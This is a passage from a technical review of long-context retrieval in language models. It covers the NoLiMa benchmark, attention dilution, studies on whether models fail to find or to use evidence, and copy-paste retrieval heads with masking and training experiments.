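Researchers have also tried to test the effect of distance without any competing text. Du and colleagues hid the added tokens from attention but left the position numbers unchanged, and accuracy still fell. Liu repeated this on the secret-code task with Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32K. Hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Liu attributes the drop to gaps in position numbers that models never see in training. If so, the method creates its own problem and can't be used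 to measure the effect of length.

### Attention dilution

Why should a missing word match matter more in a longer text? The usual explanation is attention dilution. An attention head first gives each token a raw score. It then raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total to get the attention weights. If one needle token scores $s$ points higher than each of $N$ equal competitors, its weight is

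$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+N}$$

The following example is constructed, and its values of $s$ are not measurements.

| Needle's score advantage | N = 1,000 | N = 8,000 | N = 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 12$ | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| $s = 8$ | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Suppose a shared word gives the needle an advantage of 12, and an association such as that between the opera house and Dresden gives it only 8. The head would put most of its attention on the needle in both cases in a short text, but only with the shared word in a long one. This would reproduce NoLiMa's main results: high base scores, flat accuracy on direct questions and a steep decline on the other questions.

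Under the formula, the needle's weight drops to one half when $N = e^s$, which is about 3,000 tokens for an advantage of $s = 8$ and 163,000 for $s = 12$. Each additional point of advantage multiplies this length by about 2.7.

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove a more general version. If at least $m$ other tokens score within $\Delta$ points of the needle token, its weight can be at most

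$$\frac{1}{1+m\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

With $m = N$ and $\Delta = s$, this equals the weight in the example. They also show that the needle's advantage must grow with the logarithm of the text's length to guarantee it a fixed weight in the worst case. Going from 1,000 to 32,000 competitors requires about 3.5 more points. These results are mathematical and hold for any standard head. Experiments are needed to find out how large an advantage real heads give a needle and whether the model's answer depends on it.

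In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured such advantages in Llama 3.1 8B, using the heads that attended most to the passage with the answer. On average, that passage scored about 7 to 10 points higher than repeated filler sentences, but only 2 or 3 points higher than passages on the same topic, which they had found by keyword search. The value of 8 in the example is therefore realistic against easy filler, while 12 is somewhat high. The comparison is rough because the target was a whole passage, not a single token.

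The competitors in these measurements also differed greatly in how much attention they took. On average, a token in a related passage took about 340 times as much as a token of filler. If related passages make up a tenth of the irrelevant text, they therefore take about 97% of the attention that goes to it. Most of the loss of accuracy, too, usually came with the first few related passages. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that competitors' scores do not behave like independent draws from one bell curve, an assumption that simplifies the mathematics. The number of tokens is thus a poor guide to dilution unless the kind of text stays the same.

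There is also some evidence linking attention to errors. In 126,473 trials on five models, Liu found that attention on the needle explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the model lost on the right answer, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss was small until attention on the needle fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. With a threshold like that, a fall in attention from 0.99 to 0.84 would cause little loss, but a fall from 0.75 to 0.09 would cause a large one. But Liu's result is a correlation, and it comes mainly from texts with rival codes. In texts without them, where there was little loss to explain, attention accounted for only 2% to 10% of the variation.

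Attempts to improve attention have had mixed results. Exaggerating the differences between attention scores should help if dilution is the only problem. Gao and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B by dividing all its attention scores by 0.9, and accuracy fell for every mix of passages. This isn't strong evidence against dilution, because the change affects every attention head and the model wasn't trained with it.

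Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models from scratch with either many narrow attention heads or a few wide ones. Models with wide heads did better on RULER, but differences in how sharply the heads focused did not fully explain why. In the small models, widening only the QK half of each head, which determines where it attends, raised the average score from about 31 to 38. Widening only the OV half, which determines what information it passes on, left the score at 31. Scores varied considerably between training runs, but they suggest that retrieval was limited more by where the heads attended than by how well they passed on what they found there.

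The step from shared words to a higher score is the least certain. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence from Mistral-7B, where a token that follows a two-token match with the current text gets more than twice as much attention as one that follows a single-token match, and one that follows a three-token match gets still more. In some heads, the second matching token increases attention about tenfold, or roughly 2.3 points of score. These measurements come from 2,048-token stretches of text, not from questions about a needle.

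Associations in meaning must also contribute to retrieval. *UNREAL* ranked passages from NoLiMa using the attention queries and keys of an Nvidia model, Nemotron-3-Nano, and without any training for the task, these found the right passage more often than chance. But none of these experiments measured $s$ for the same needle with and without a shared word. It is still conjecture that the shared word raises $s$ by several points and that this difference causes the decline on NoLiMa.

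## Does the model fail to find the needle or to use it?

When a model names the wrong character, it may have failed to find the needle, or found it but drawn no conclusion from it. NoLiMa's scores can't distinguish these failures because they record only whether the answer contains the right name.

The distinction between finding the needle and using it is also less clear in NoLiMa than in an ordinary needle test, because nothing marks the needle as relevant until the model has connected the opera house with Dresden. If a model reads the sentence but misses that connection, the error could be counted as a failure to find the needle or a failure to use it.

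### Naming the line as well as the character

Banerjee and colleagues numbered the lines of NoLiMa haystacks and asked models to give the supporting line numbers along with the character's name. They scored the answer alone, the citation alone, and the two together.

The test used two facts from NoLiMa, that a character is lactose intolerant and that a character is vegan, each in both word orders, which gave four sentences. One-hop questions concern milk or fish-based meals. Two-hop questions concern cappuccino or brandade, a dish of salt cod, so the model must also know what these contain. The haystacks ran from 10,000 to 1 million characters, or from about 2,000 to more than 200,000 tokens. Each sentence was placed at four depths, for a total of 16 trials per model at each length and for each type of question. The test covered eight closed and three open models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus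 4.6 were included only in a separate test on research papers.

The table gives the number of correct answers out of 16 when the prompt asked for the name alone. It includes the five models that could accept the longest haystack.

| Model | One-hop, 10K characters | One-hop, 100K | One-hop, 1M | Two-hop, 10K | Two-hop, 100K | Two-hop, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
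| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most informative case. At 1 million characters, it correctly answered every question about milk and fish but only 6 of 16 about cappuccino and brandade, although the needles and the haystack were the same. Not knowing the ingredients can't explain the errors, because it answered all 16 correctly in the shortest text. So the model could still find the needle at 1 million characters, but it often failed to when the question named a food or drink instead of its ingredient.

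Sixteen trials is a small sample, and the scores vary erratically with length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 two-hop questions correctly at 500,000 characters and 11 at 600,000. Asking for citations also changes what the test measures. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on two-hop questions from 11 to 16 at 500,000 characters, but lowered GPT-4o's score from 14 to 7 at 200,000.

With a single needle, models that answered correctly nearly always cited the right line too, so they were not just guessing names. At 1 million characters under the citation prompt, GPT-4.1 answered 81% of one-hop questions correctly, and 81% both correctly and with the right citation. But this is little evidence of whether the models found the needle when they answered wrongly.

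In the more revealing **two-needle setting**, a second sentence supplies the fact that the model would otherwise need to know, such as that cappuccino contains steamed milk. Banerjee and colleagues kept the sentence about the character in the middle of the haystack and moved the second sentence around. A full citation must include both sentences.

The second sentence contains the question's keyword, so a model can find it by matching words, but the sentence about the character does not. OpenAI's o3-mini cited the second sentence in 88.4% of trials and the character's sentence in 54.9%, as one would expect of a model that relies on matching words. GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern, with 20.9% for the second sentence and 71.3% for the character's. Sonnet 4.5 was similar, at 21.4% and 64.6%. Banerjee and colleagues treat such gaps as failures of retrieval, but a model that had trouble with retrieval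 would probably miss the character's sentence more often than the one with the keyword. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 probably left out the second sentence because they had already learned in training that cappuccino contains milk and didn't need the sentence to answer.

In the **contradictory two-needle setting**, the model can't rely on that knowledge and has to answer from the text, because the second sentence falsely states, for example, that black coffee contains whole milk or that falafel contains minced lamb. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.2%, and accuracy with both citations fell from 49.9% to 44.0%. By these averages, the gap between answering correctly and citing correctly was 26 points before and 25 after, although Banerjee and colleagues write that contradiction widens it.

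The modest fall suggests that models often read the second sentence without citing it, but they could also have guessed. A question about who cannot drink black coffee implies that somebody can't, and a character with lactose intolerance is the obvious candidate.

Citations of the character's sentence are better evidence about the wrong answers. In the two-needle setting, GLM-5.2 answered 79% of questions correctly and cited that sentence in 78.5% of trials. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 28% and 26.1%, and for Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning 12% and 11.8%. If these models had often found the right sentence but given the wrong name, they would have cited it more often than they answered correctly. That kind of failure therefore looks rare, although the rates are averages and aren't matched trial by trial. Citations can't rule out cases where a model read the sentence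 but missed its relevance, because it wouldn't have cited the sentence then either.

Asking for a brief explanation before the answer and the citation raised accuracy by an average of 12.3 points on two-hop questions, where the association is longer, and by 2.2 points on one-hop questions. The explanation may help by supplying a word that is in the needle but not in the question. Once a model has written that brandade is a fish dish and that a vegan could not eat it, it can find the needle by matching the word "vegan". Nobody seems to have tested this by checking which words the explanations contain.

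### What "retrieval" means in the study's title

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is retrieval, not reading, but they mean retrieval by a separate search system that picks out passages for the model to read. On a set of news questions that each need two to four facts, the system's ten top-ranked passages included at least one of the facts for 82% of questions and all of them for 19%. These figures measure the search system's performance, not a model's ability to find a needle in a text it has been given whole.

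Their searches of NoLiMa haystacks help explain the model's own difficulty. In the longest haystack, a search by embeddings had to return 104 of 5,671 lines to include the needle for every one-hop question, and BM25, the keyword formula, had to return 307. A reranker, which is a language model trained to score a line against a question, put the needle first at every length. Llama 3.3 70B likewise detected needles in short chunks almost perfectly. Models therefore recognise the needle easily when they judge each line or short chunk against the question, but do worse when they have to find it in the whole haystack at once.

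The researchers then gave four models the same retrieved lines in two orders, one from the embedding search and one from the reranker. The models answered better with the reranker's order in 15 of 20 comparisons and worse in two. Each comparison used only eight questions, but the text was identical apart from its order, so these models could use the evidence and did so more often when it came early.

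### Perfect recitation, worse answers

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They made the evidence as easy as possible to find by putting all of it in one block at the start of the text, followed by irrelevant material and then the question. The problems were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming, and an artificial task in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them.

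To check retrieval, the researchers asked the model in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, about as many as when the problems were in their short form. But its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than in the short form.

In one of their examples of such a failure, the problem sets x1 to 100 and x2 equal to x1, and asks for x3, which is x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces inserted before the question, the model wrote that x2 equals 100 and that x3 is x2 + 46, but then wrote that it did not have the value of x2.

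The most convincing control puts the spaces before the evidence and the question directly after the evidence. The model then has almost nothing to search through, and the evidence is as close to the question as in a short prompt. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B with 30,000 spaces. The experiment in which Du and colleagues hid the added tokens completely is less convincing, because Liu traced a similar drop to gaps in the position numbers.

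The closed models were less affected. With up to 30,000 spaces between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored no lower on the adding task, and GPT-4o scored 7 points lower on school mathematics. The results for Claude are hard to trust because the published table gives the same four numbers for the adding task and the programming task.

A two-step remedy supports their interpretation. The model first recites the evidence, then solves the problem in a new, short prompt that contains only the recitation. On school mathematics problems at 26,250 tokens, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without added text. Mistral could evidently retrieve the information from the long text but often failed to use it there.

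However, reciting a passage differs somewhat from finding a particular detail in it. When a model recites, each copied token leads to the next, which is the kind of task an induction head can do. To add three variables out of 50, the model has to go back to three particular lines among many that look alike. It could recite all 50 variables and still read the wrong one while adding. Some of what Du and colleagues count as failure to use the evidence may therefore be failure to find a detail in it.

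### Do the two results conflict?

The two studies mostly concern different tasks. Du and colleagues made the evidence easy to find and the problem comparatively hard to solve. In NoLiMa, the needle is hard to find, but a model that has connected it with the question only has to copy a name. Longer inputs can harm both the ability to find evidence and the ability to use it, and a test that strains one of these will mainly show harm to that one.

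Another test by Banerjee and colleagues helps to compare the two. They hid two facts among thousands of unrelated ones, for instance that Himalaya Inc. launched a smart wearable called FitBand and that the company is based in Mumbai. They then asked which smart wearable a company based in Mumbai had launched. Answering requires both facts, but the question repeats words from each. Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% on this test at lengths up to 700,000 characters, but 50% on NoLiMa's two-hop questions at 700,000 characters.

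So length did not stop Sonnet 4.5 from combining facts when the words matched. The comparison isn't exact, because the filler consisted of short unrelated statements instead of passages from books. But it suggests that most of this model's losses on NoLiMa occur before it has found the needle. For the smaller models that Du and colleagues tested, trouble using the evidence probably adds to the loss.

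### Helping the model search

If finding the needle is the main difficulty, help with the search should recover much of the lost accuracy. Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (*Tagging-Augmented Generation*, 2025) tested this by having a language model read the haystack in chunks and put tags, such as "Foods" or "Buildings & Landmarks", around the chunks that fitted a category. The prompt for the model being tested defined the categories and stated that the answer was more likely to be in a tagged section.

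The researchers derived these categories from NoLiMa's list of needle keywords, so they call the tags "privileged". For comparison, they used spaCy, a standard language-processing tool, to tag general categories such as people, places and dates. In another test, they left the haystack untagged and only added the definitions to the prompt. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its written reasoning turned on.

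| Condition | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 250 tokens | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 32K | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 250 tokens | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags or definitions | 81.2 | 32.7 | 94.7 | 45.6 |
| Definitions only | 91.3 | 36.5 | 97.1 | 49.9 |
| Definitions and spaCy tags | 88.8 | 34.6 | 95.1 | 47.9 |
| Definitions and privileged tags | 87.5 | 38.5 | 95.2 | 52.4 |

The privileged tags raised accuracy at 32K by 5.8 points for Claude 3.5 and 6.8 for Claude 3.7. Pal and colleagues report a gain of over 17%, which is relative to Claude 3.5's low score without the tags. Both models had lost nearly 50 points between 250 tokens and 32K, so the tags recovered about an eighth of the loss for Claude 3.5 and a seventh for Claude 3.7.

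Most of that gain came from the definitions alone, which describe what kinds of things matter but don't mark any place in the text. The definitions also helped at 250 tokens, where there is hardly anything to search. Marking the passages added only 2 to 2.5 points. This small gain is weak evidence against a search problem, because the tags did not single out the needle. In the paper's example, a passage in which someone eats dumplings is tagged "Foods". The "Buildings & Landmarks" tag also doesn't connect an opera house with a particular city.

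Two stronger interventions brought larger gains. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* describes a method that adjusts how a model encodes token positions based on the question. The method raised the NoLiMa score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 36.7 to 56.5 at 4K and from 17.2 to 29.1 at 32K. This type of position encoding is applied to an attention head's queries and keys but not its values, so adjusting it first affects which tokens the head attends to. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained less at 32K, from 4.0 to 8.3.

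The system in *UNREAL* splits the text into chunks of about 140 tokens, ranks them using the model's own internal representations and gives the model only the highest-ranked ones. At 128K tokens, this raised the NoLiMa score of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano from 1.0% to 24.8%. Passing on more chunks helped at first, because the needle was more often among them, but then lowered the score as irrelevant chunks accumulated. Since the method also shortens the text the model reads, the gain could come from the model finding the needle more easily, using it more easily or both.

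### Which properties of a task make long texts hard

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) removes meaning from the task. The model reads a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters, or about 128,000 tokens, and looks for a run of strings that meets a condition. In the simpler version, each string in the run must contain certain letters. In the harder version, five strings in a row must be in alphabetical order, so the prompt contains nothing the model could match with the target.

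The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the alphabetical task, with all three models set to high reasoning effort. A decoy is a run of five words in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair.

| Variant | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a run of five | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Eight decoys scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Eight decoys next to the target | 98 | 70 | 64 |
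| Find the longest run | 23 | 12 | 2 |

Performance collapsed when eight decoys were scattered through the text, but the same number placed near the target did no harm. The decoys were the same kind in both cases, so the models can evidently tell a sorted run from a nearly sorted one, but they could not make that comparison across a long text. Jain and Velingker suggest that a cluster of near-sorted runs forms a distinctive region, which would lead the model to the target. Scattered decoys did much less harm with words from real documents. Opus fell from 61% to 49%, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%.

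The number of items to search mattered separately from the number of tokens. Jain and Velingker shortened the words so that 60,000 fitted into the same 128,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. It had a larger allowance for written reasoning here than in the table. The wording of the request also mattered. A model asked for the longest run has to rule out every other candidate, while one asked for a run of five can stop once it finds one.

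To see whether models found the right run and then garbled it, the researchers checked the first word of each wrong answer. It was never correct, and they conclude that the models failed to locate the run. This rules out garbled copying, but a model that found a decoy and failed to check it properly would also begin with the wrong word. The most common cause of failure was that the model used up its 16,000 output tokens, so many failures were not real answers. NoLiMa's questions need far less checking, so these results are better evidence about searching without a matching word than about associations such as the one between Dresden and its opera house.

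### How models of 2026 score on NoLiMa

*MiniCPM-SALA* (MiniCPM Team, 2026) gives the most useful recent scores on NoLiMa itself. It compares MiniCPM-SALA, an open model with 9 billion parameters, with four other models of similar size.

| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-SALA | 54.5 | 43.0 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.4 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-v2 | 19.7 | 11.8 | 5.8 |
| Falcon-H1R | 14.9 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
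| Ministral-3-R | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

At 32K, MiniCPM-SALA scored higher than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B did in the original test (42.7), but lower than GPT-4o (69.7). The team gives no base scores, so length may not be the only cause of a low score such as Ministral's.

The scores of small open models therefore still fall steeply as length increases. This decline also remains specific to this kind of test. At 128K, *MiniCPM-SALA* reports a RULER score of 89.4 for the model that scored 23.9 on NoLiMa.

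No score on the full NoLiMa test appears to be public for the leading closed models of late 2026. LLM Stats' *NoLiMa 64K* leaderboard, last updated in June 2026, lists only MiniCPM-SALA. The closest substitutes are the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on the evidence-citing version. Both models were nearly perfect on one-hop questions at 1 million characters, so the problem has probably shrunk considerably for the strongest models. But that version covers only two of NoLiMa's facts, with far fewer trials than the original.

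## Copy-paste retrieval heads in ordinary needle tests

Much of the evidence so far suggests that models do badly on NoLiMa because they fail to find the needle. Researchers have also looked for the cause inside the model, in the attention heads that read from the needle. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a small set of heads that copy the needle into the answer, which they called retrieval heads. They concluded that these heads are the main reason a model can pass the ordinary needle test. "Copy-paste retrieval head" is a more exact name, because the method selects heads only for copying.

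### The copy score

In this test, the needle is itself the answer. Wu and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that the model should answer by repeating the sentence. At each step of the reply, they looked at the token that each head attended to most. If that token lay in the needle and was identical to the token the model was writing, they counted it as copied by that head. The head's score is the share of the needle that it copied:

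$$\text{copy score of head } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle, and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied.

Suppose the needle is "eat sandwiches in Dolores Park on warm and sunny days", each word is one token, and the model repeats all ten. Four hypothetical heads would score as follows.

| Head | Where it attends most | Tokens copied | Score |
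|---|---|---|---|
| A | the matching needle token at every step but the first | 9 | 0.9 |
| B | the matching token for "Dolores" and "Park", otherwise the start of the text | 2 | 0.2 |
| C | always the needle, but one token before the matching one | 0 | 0 |
| D | the start of the text (40% of its attention), with 30% on the matching token | 0 | 0 |

Heads C and D score zero even though both read from the needle throughout. The score also doesn't measure what a head contributes to the output. Head B scores for reading "Dolores" while the model writes "Dolores", even if other heads supplied the word. If the model wrote "have a picnic" instead of "eat sandwiches", no head could score on those words. Gema and colleagues call this a literal-copy criterion.

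Wu and colleagues used three question-needle pairs, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and 10 needle positions, for a total of about 600 tests per model. They averaged each head's scores across the tests and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. For Mistral 7B, raising the number of needles from 10 to 100 did not change which heads they detected.

### A small and stable group

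The researchers tested models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, with 6 to 34 billion parameters. About 3% to 6% of the heads in each model qualified as retrieval heads, or about 30 to 60 heads in a model with 1,024, such as Llama 2 7B. Fewer than 1% of all heads scored above 0.5, and 45% to 73% never copied anything.

An average of 0.1 can mean that a head copies a tenth of the needle every time, or all of it in one test out of ten. Wu and colleagues also measured how often each head copied at least one token. In a version of Llama 2 7B trained further on long texts, 12 heads did so in every test. Weaker heads copied only certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park".

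Further training hardly changed which heads copied text. The correlation between a base model's scores and those of a model derived from it was 0.84 for Llama 2, 0.87 for Qwen1.5 and 0.91 for Mistral and Mixtral. Between model families it was close to zero, which Wu and colleagues attributed to differences in training. But heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so the scores of two separately trained models would not correlate even if both had the same kinds of head.

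Tokui and colleagues checked this persistence in their small models, which they trained first on sequences of 4,096 tokens and then on sequences of 262,144. Nearly all the heads that scored at least 0.1 before the long-text training still did afterwards. In the models with the narrowest heads, the average number of such heads rose from 4 to 7.

The same heads can become more useful even when their attention matrices don't change. Tokui and colleagues repeated the long-text training with all the attention matrices frozen and only the rest of the model learning. In the models with the widest heads, the average RULER score rose by 7.4 points, and training the attention matrices as well added only 2.3. Most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere in the model. Those changes can alter the input to the heads, and so where they attend.

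### Masking the heads

To test whether models need these heads, Wu and colleagues masked the heads with the highest copy scores and ran new needle tests. With the top 20 heads masked, the long-text version of Llama 2 7B scored 63.6, compared with 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. With the top 50 masked, about 5% of the total, all three models in this experiment scored below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less.

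The replies remained fluent but lost details from the needle. After the researchers masked the strongest heads, a reply might mention the sandwich but omit Dolores Park. After they masked more, the model gave made-up answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. The remaining retrieval heads then attended mostly to the start of the text.

Even without masking, models sometimes failed by copying an irrelevant passage from the haystack. In these cases the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong sentences, as would happen if a model could copy text but failed to find the right passage. Wu and colleagues do not say how common these errors were.

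Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B on other tasks. In one, GPT-4 wrote questions and answers about paragraphs from recent news articles, which Mistral could not have memorised. The others included school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), with and without chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps before answering. The table gives the scores from the 2025 version of their paper.

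| Task | No masking | 50 retrieval heads | 100 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 55.7 | 47.5 | 32.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| Mathematics, with reasoning | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| Exam questions, with reasoning | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| Mathematics, answer only | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Exam questions, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |

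The result is clearest for the news questions, because masking random heads did almost no harm there. GPT-4 wrote each question from the paragraph that answered it, so the question and paragraph probably shared many words.

The reasoning results are harder to interpret. Masking 100 random heads cut the mathematics score by more than half, so part of the damage from masking retrieval heads comes from removing that many heads of any kind. Only 3% to 6% of heads qualify as retrieval heads, which is fewer than 100, so the 100 masked as retrieval heads must include some with copy scores below 0.1.

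Even so, masking retrieval heads did more harm than masking random ones. In one problem, the model had to find the total price of three pairs each of shorts, pants and shoes, and with 100 retrieval heads masked, it left out the shoes. The problem is only a few sentences long, so these heads seem to matter whenever the model has to carry details from its input into its reply, even over short distances.

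Wu and colleagues conclude that answers without written reasoning depend mainly on knowledge stored in the model. Scores on the exam questions barely changed after masking, which supports this conclusion. The mathematics scores can't support it, because the model got almost nothing right without written reasoning even before masking.

### Induction heads and retrieval heads

Induction heads also copy from earlier text, and they inspired Wu and colleagues' search for retrieval heads. Researchers usually distinguish the two by what triggers the copying, which is a repeated token for an induction head and a question for a retrieval head.

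The standard test for induction heads uses repeated random tokens and contains no question. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B gave the right tokens an average attention weight of 0.3 or more, and the highest averages reached 0.98.

But the copy score doesn't separate the two kinds. In the ten-token example, the model needs the question only to find the first word. Once it has written "eat", an induction head can follow the rest of the needle word by word, as with the magic word, and earn a point each time. Head A scores 0.9 because it misses only the first word, so it could be an induction head that doesn't use the question at all.

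In real replies, an induction head would have to match a longer phrase to find the right place, because a common word such as "in" occurs throughout the haystack. But if the reply begins by repeating the question, an induction head could find even the first word of the answer.

Wu and colleagues argue that they did not simply rediscover induction heads. They say the earlier work studied how models with under a billion parameters learn from examples in the prompt, whereas they studied larger models answering questions directly. Neither point shows that the heads work differently. The size comparison also understates the earlier work, since Olsson and colleagues included models with 40 layers, more than the 32 in Llama 2 7B. Scoring each head only on the first token of the answer, in replies that don't repeat the question, would be a better way to tell retrieval heads from induction heads.

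### What the copy score leaves out

The copy score measures whether a head copies the answer, not how the model used the question to find the needle. A head that copies "Yuki" gets the same credit whether the question mentions the Semper Opera House or Dresden. If the model names someone else, the head gets no credit, whether it was unable to copy the name or other parts of the model never directed it to the needle.

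Wu and colleagues write that the activation of retrieval heads explains whether an answer is faithful to the text. But inactive copying heads may only be a symptom of an earlier failed search. So the retrieval score alone can't explain why models depend on matching words to find the needle. The masking experiments can't explain it either, because the Dolores Park question repeats much of its needle, and masking a head removes both its reading and its writing.

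The researchers claim that retrieval heads also help with paraphrasing, but their evidence is a few examples in an appendix. In one, the model had to reword a sentence about the crystal-clear waters of "Virelia's Crescent Lake". With 100 random heads masked, it wrote about the lake's "limpid waters", but with 100 retrieval heads masked, it described a waterfall at a place called "Vire's Crest". This shows that retrieval heads help the model reword a text, but even a good paraphrase has to copy the lake's name. The model was also given the sentence directly, so it did not have to find it using a reworded question.

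Other methods of selecting heads measure something closer to the search itself. Zhang, Yin and colleagues, in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score heads by the attention from the question to the relevant text. Gema and colleagues have also tested models on NoLiMa with heads selected for copying disabled.

### Different heads for different tokens

The averages in Wu and colleagues' method don't show changes from one token to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues apply the same copying rule to each token separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads were copying at each step of the magic-word test, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at some point. More than half of the active heads typically changed between one token and the next.

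Lin and colleagues compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 heads that copied most on average. They measured overlap by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.35, and it fell to 0.12 when they extended the fixed list to 100 heads. They conclude that the active heads are not simply drawn from a somewhat larger fixed pool.

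The figures suggest the opposite. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, the overlap could not exceed 0.13 even if every active head were on the list. An overlap of 0.12 therefore means about 12 of the 13 were on it. The other four models show the same pattern, though less strongly in Qwen3-8B. Most copying thus seems to come from a pool of about 100 heads, with different ones active at different times, while many of the 238 are active only rarely.

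To see which heads the model needs, Lin and colleagues ran it twice for each token. They identified the heads that were copying in the first run, then masked them in the second. The model lost nearly all its ability to repeat the magic word. Masking an equal number of heads from the fixed list did less harm, and so did masking random heads.

This comparison favours the momentary set, because the researchers choose it after seeing which heads are copying the right token. Some heads on the fixed list will be inactive at that step, so masking them has little effect. The scoring also exaggerates small errors, since a single wrong character in the long random string counts as failure. If the string were 20 tokens long and the model got each token right 95% of the time, it would reproduce the whole string 36% of the time.

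In another experiment, Lin and colleagues masked increasing numbers of the active heads in texts of 5,000 tokens. When they masked five or more, an average of 4.5 to 7 previously inactive heads from the fixed list started copying at the peak step. These replacements did not preserve the model's accuracy, which had fallen from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were masked. A model thus has reserve copying heads, so masking a few heads may understate how much it normally uses the masked ones.

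Lin and colleagues also found that the model's internal state at one token correlates strongly with which heads will copy at the next, which they interpret as planning. A simpler explanation is that the state encodes whether the model is in the middle of copying a string, which would be enough to predict further copying. The question in this test also contains "magic word", so the literal match for finding the needle is always present.

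### Training models to copy better

If copying heads limit performance on long texts, strengthening them should help. Ma and Okazaki (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *From Interpretability to Performance*. They masked the 40 heads whose copy scores exceeded 0.1, then had the intact and masked models answer the same ordinary chat requests, which averaged only 64 tokens. Finally, they trained the intact model to prefer its own answers to the masked model's.

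The masked model's mistakes, which again involve copying details from a short prompt, show what the training discouraged. When asked to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Biotechnology, the model shortened the name to "Chengdu", the city where the company is located, and got the address wrong.

Ma and Okazaki evaluated the trained model on HELMET at 128K tokens. As a control, they trained another copy of the model in the same way but masked 40 randomly chosen heads with low copy scores.

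| Task | Before training | Trained with retrieval heads masked | Trained with other heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with citations | 3.09 | 5.25 | 3.45 |
| Re-ranking passages | 13.73 | 18.16 | 11.38 |
| Synthetic recall | 95.13 | 95.44 | 96.69 |
| Questions with retrieved passages | 58.58 | 59.71 | 59.00 |
| Questions about long documents | 42.69 | 43.84 | 40.93 |
| Learning from many examples | 83.80 | 84.92 | 84.28 |
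| Summaries | 27.81 | 33.45 | 34.62 |
| Average | 46.40 | 48.68 | 47.19 |

The average rose by 2.3 points, but the control also produced a gain about a third as large. The gain in summaries was not specific to copying heads, because the control gained slightly more. Masking these heads made a clear difference only in citation and re-ranking. Ma and Okazaki describe the citation result as a 70% improvement, though the score was only about 5 out of 100. Synthetic recall, which resembles an ordinary needle test, had little room to improve.

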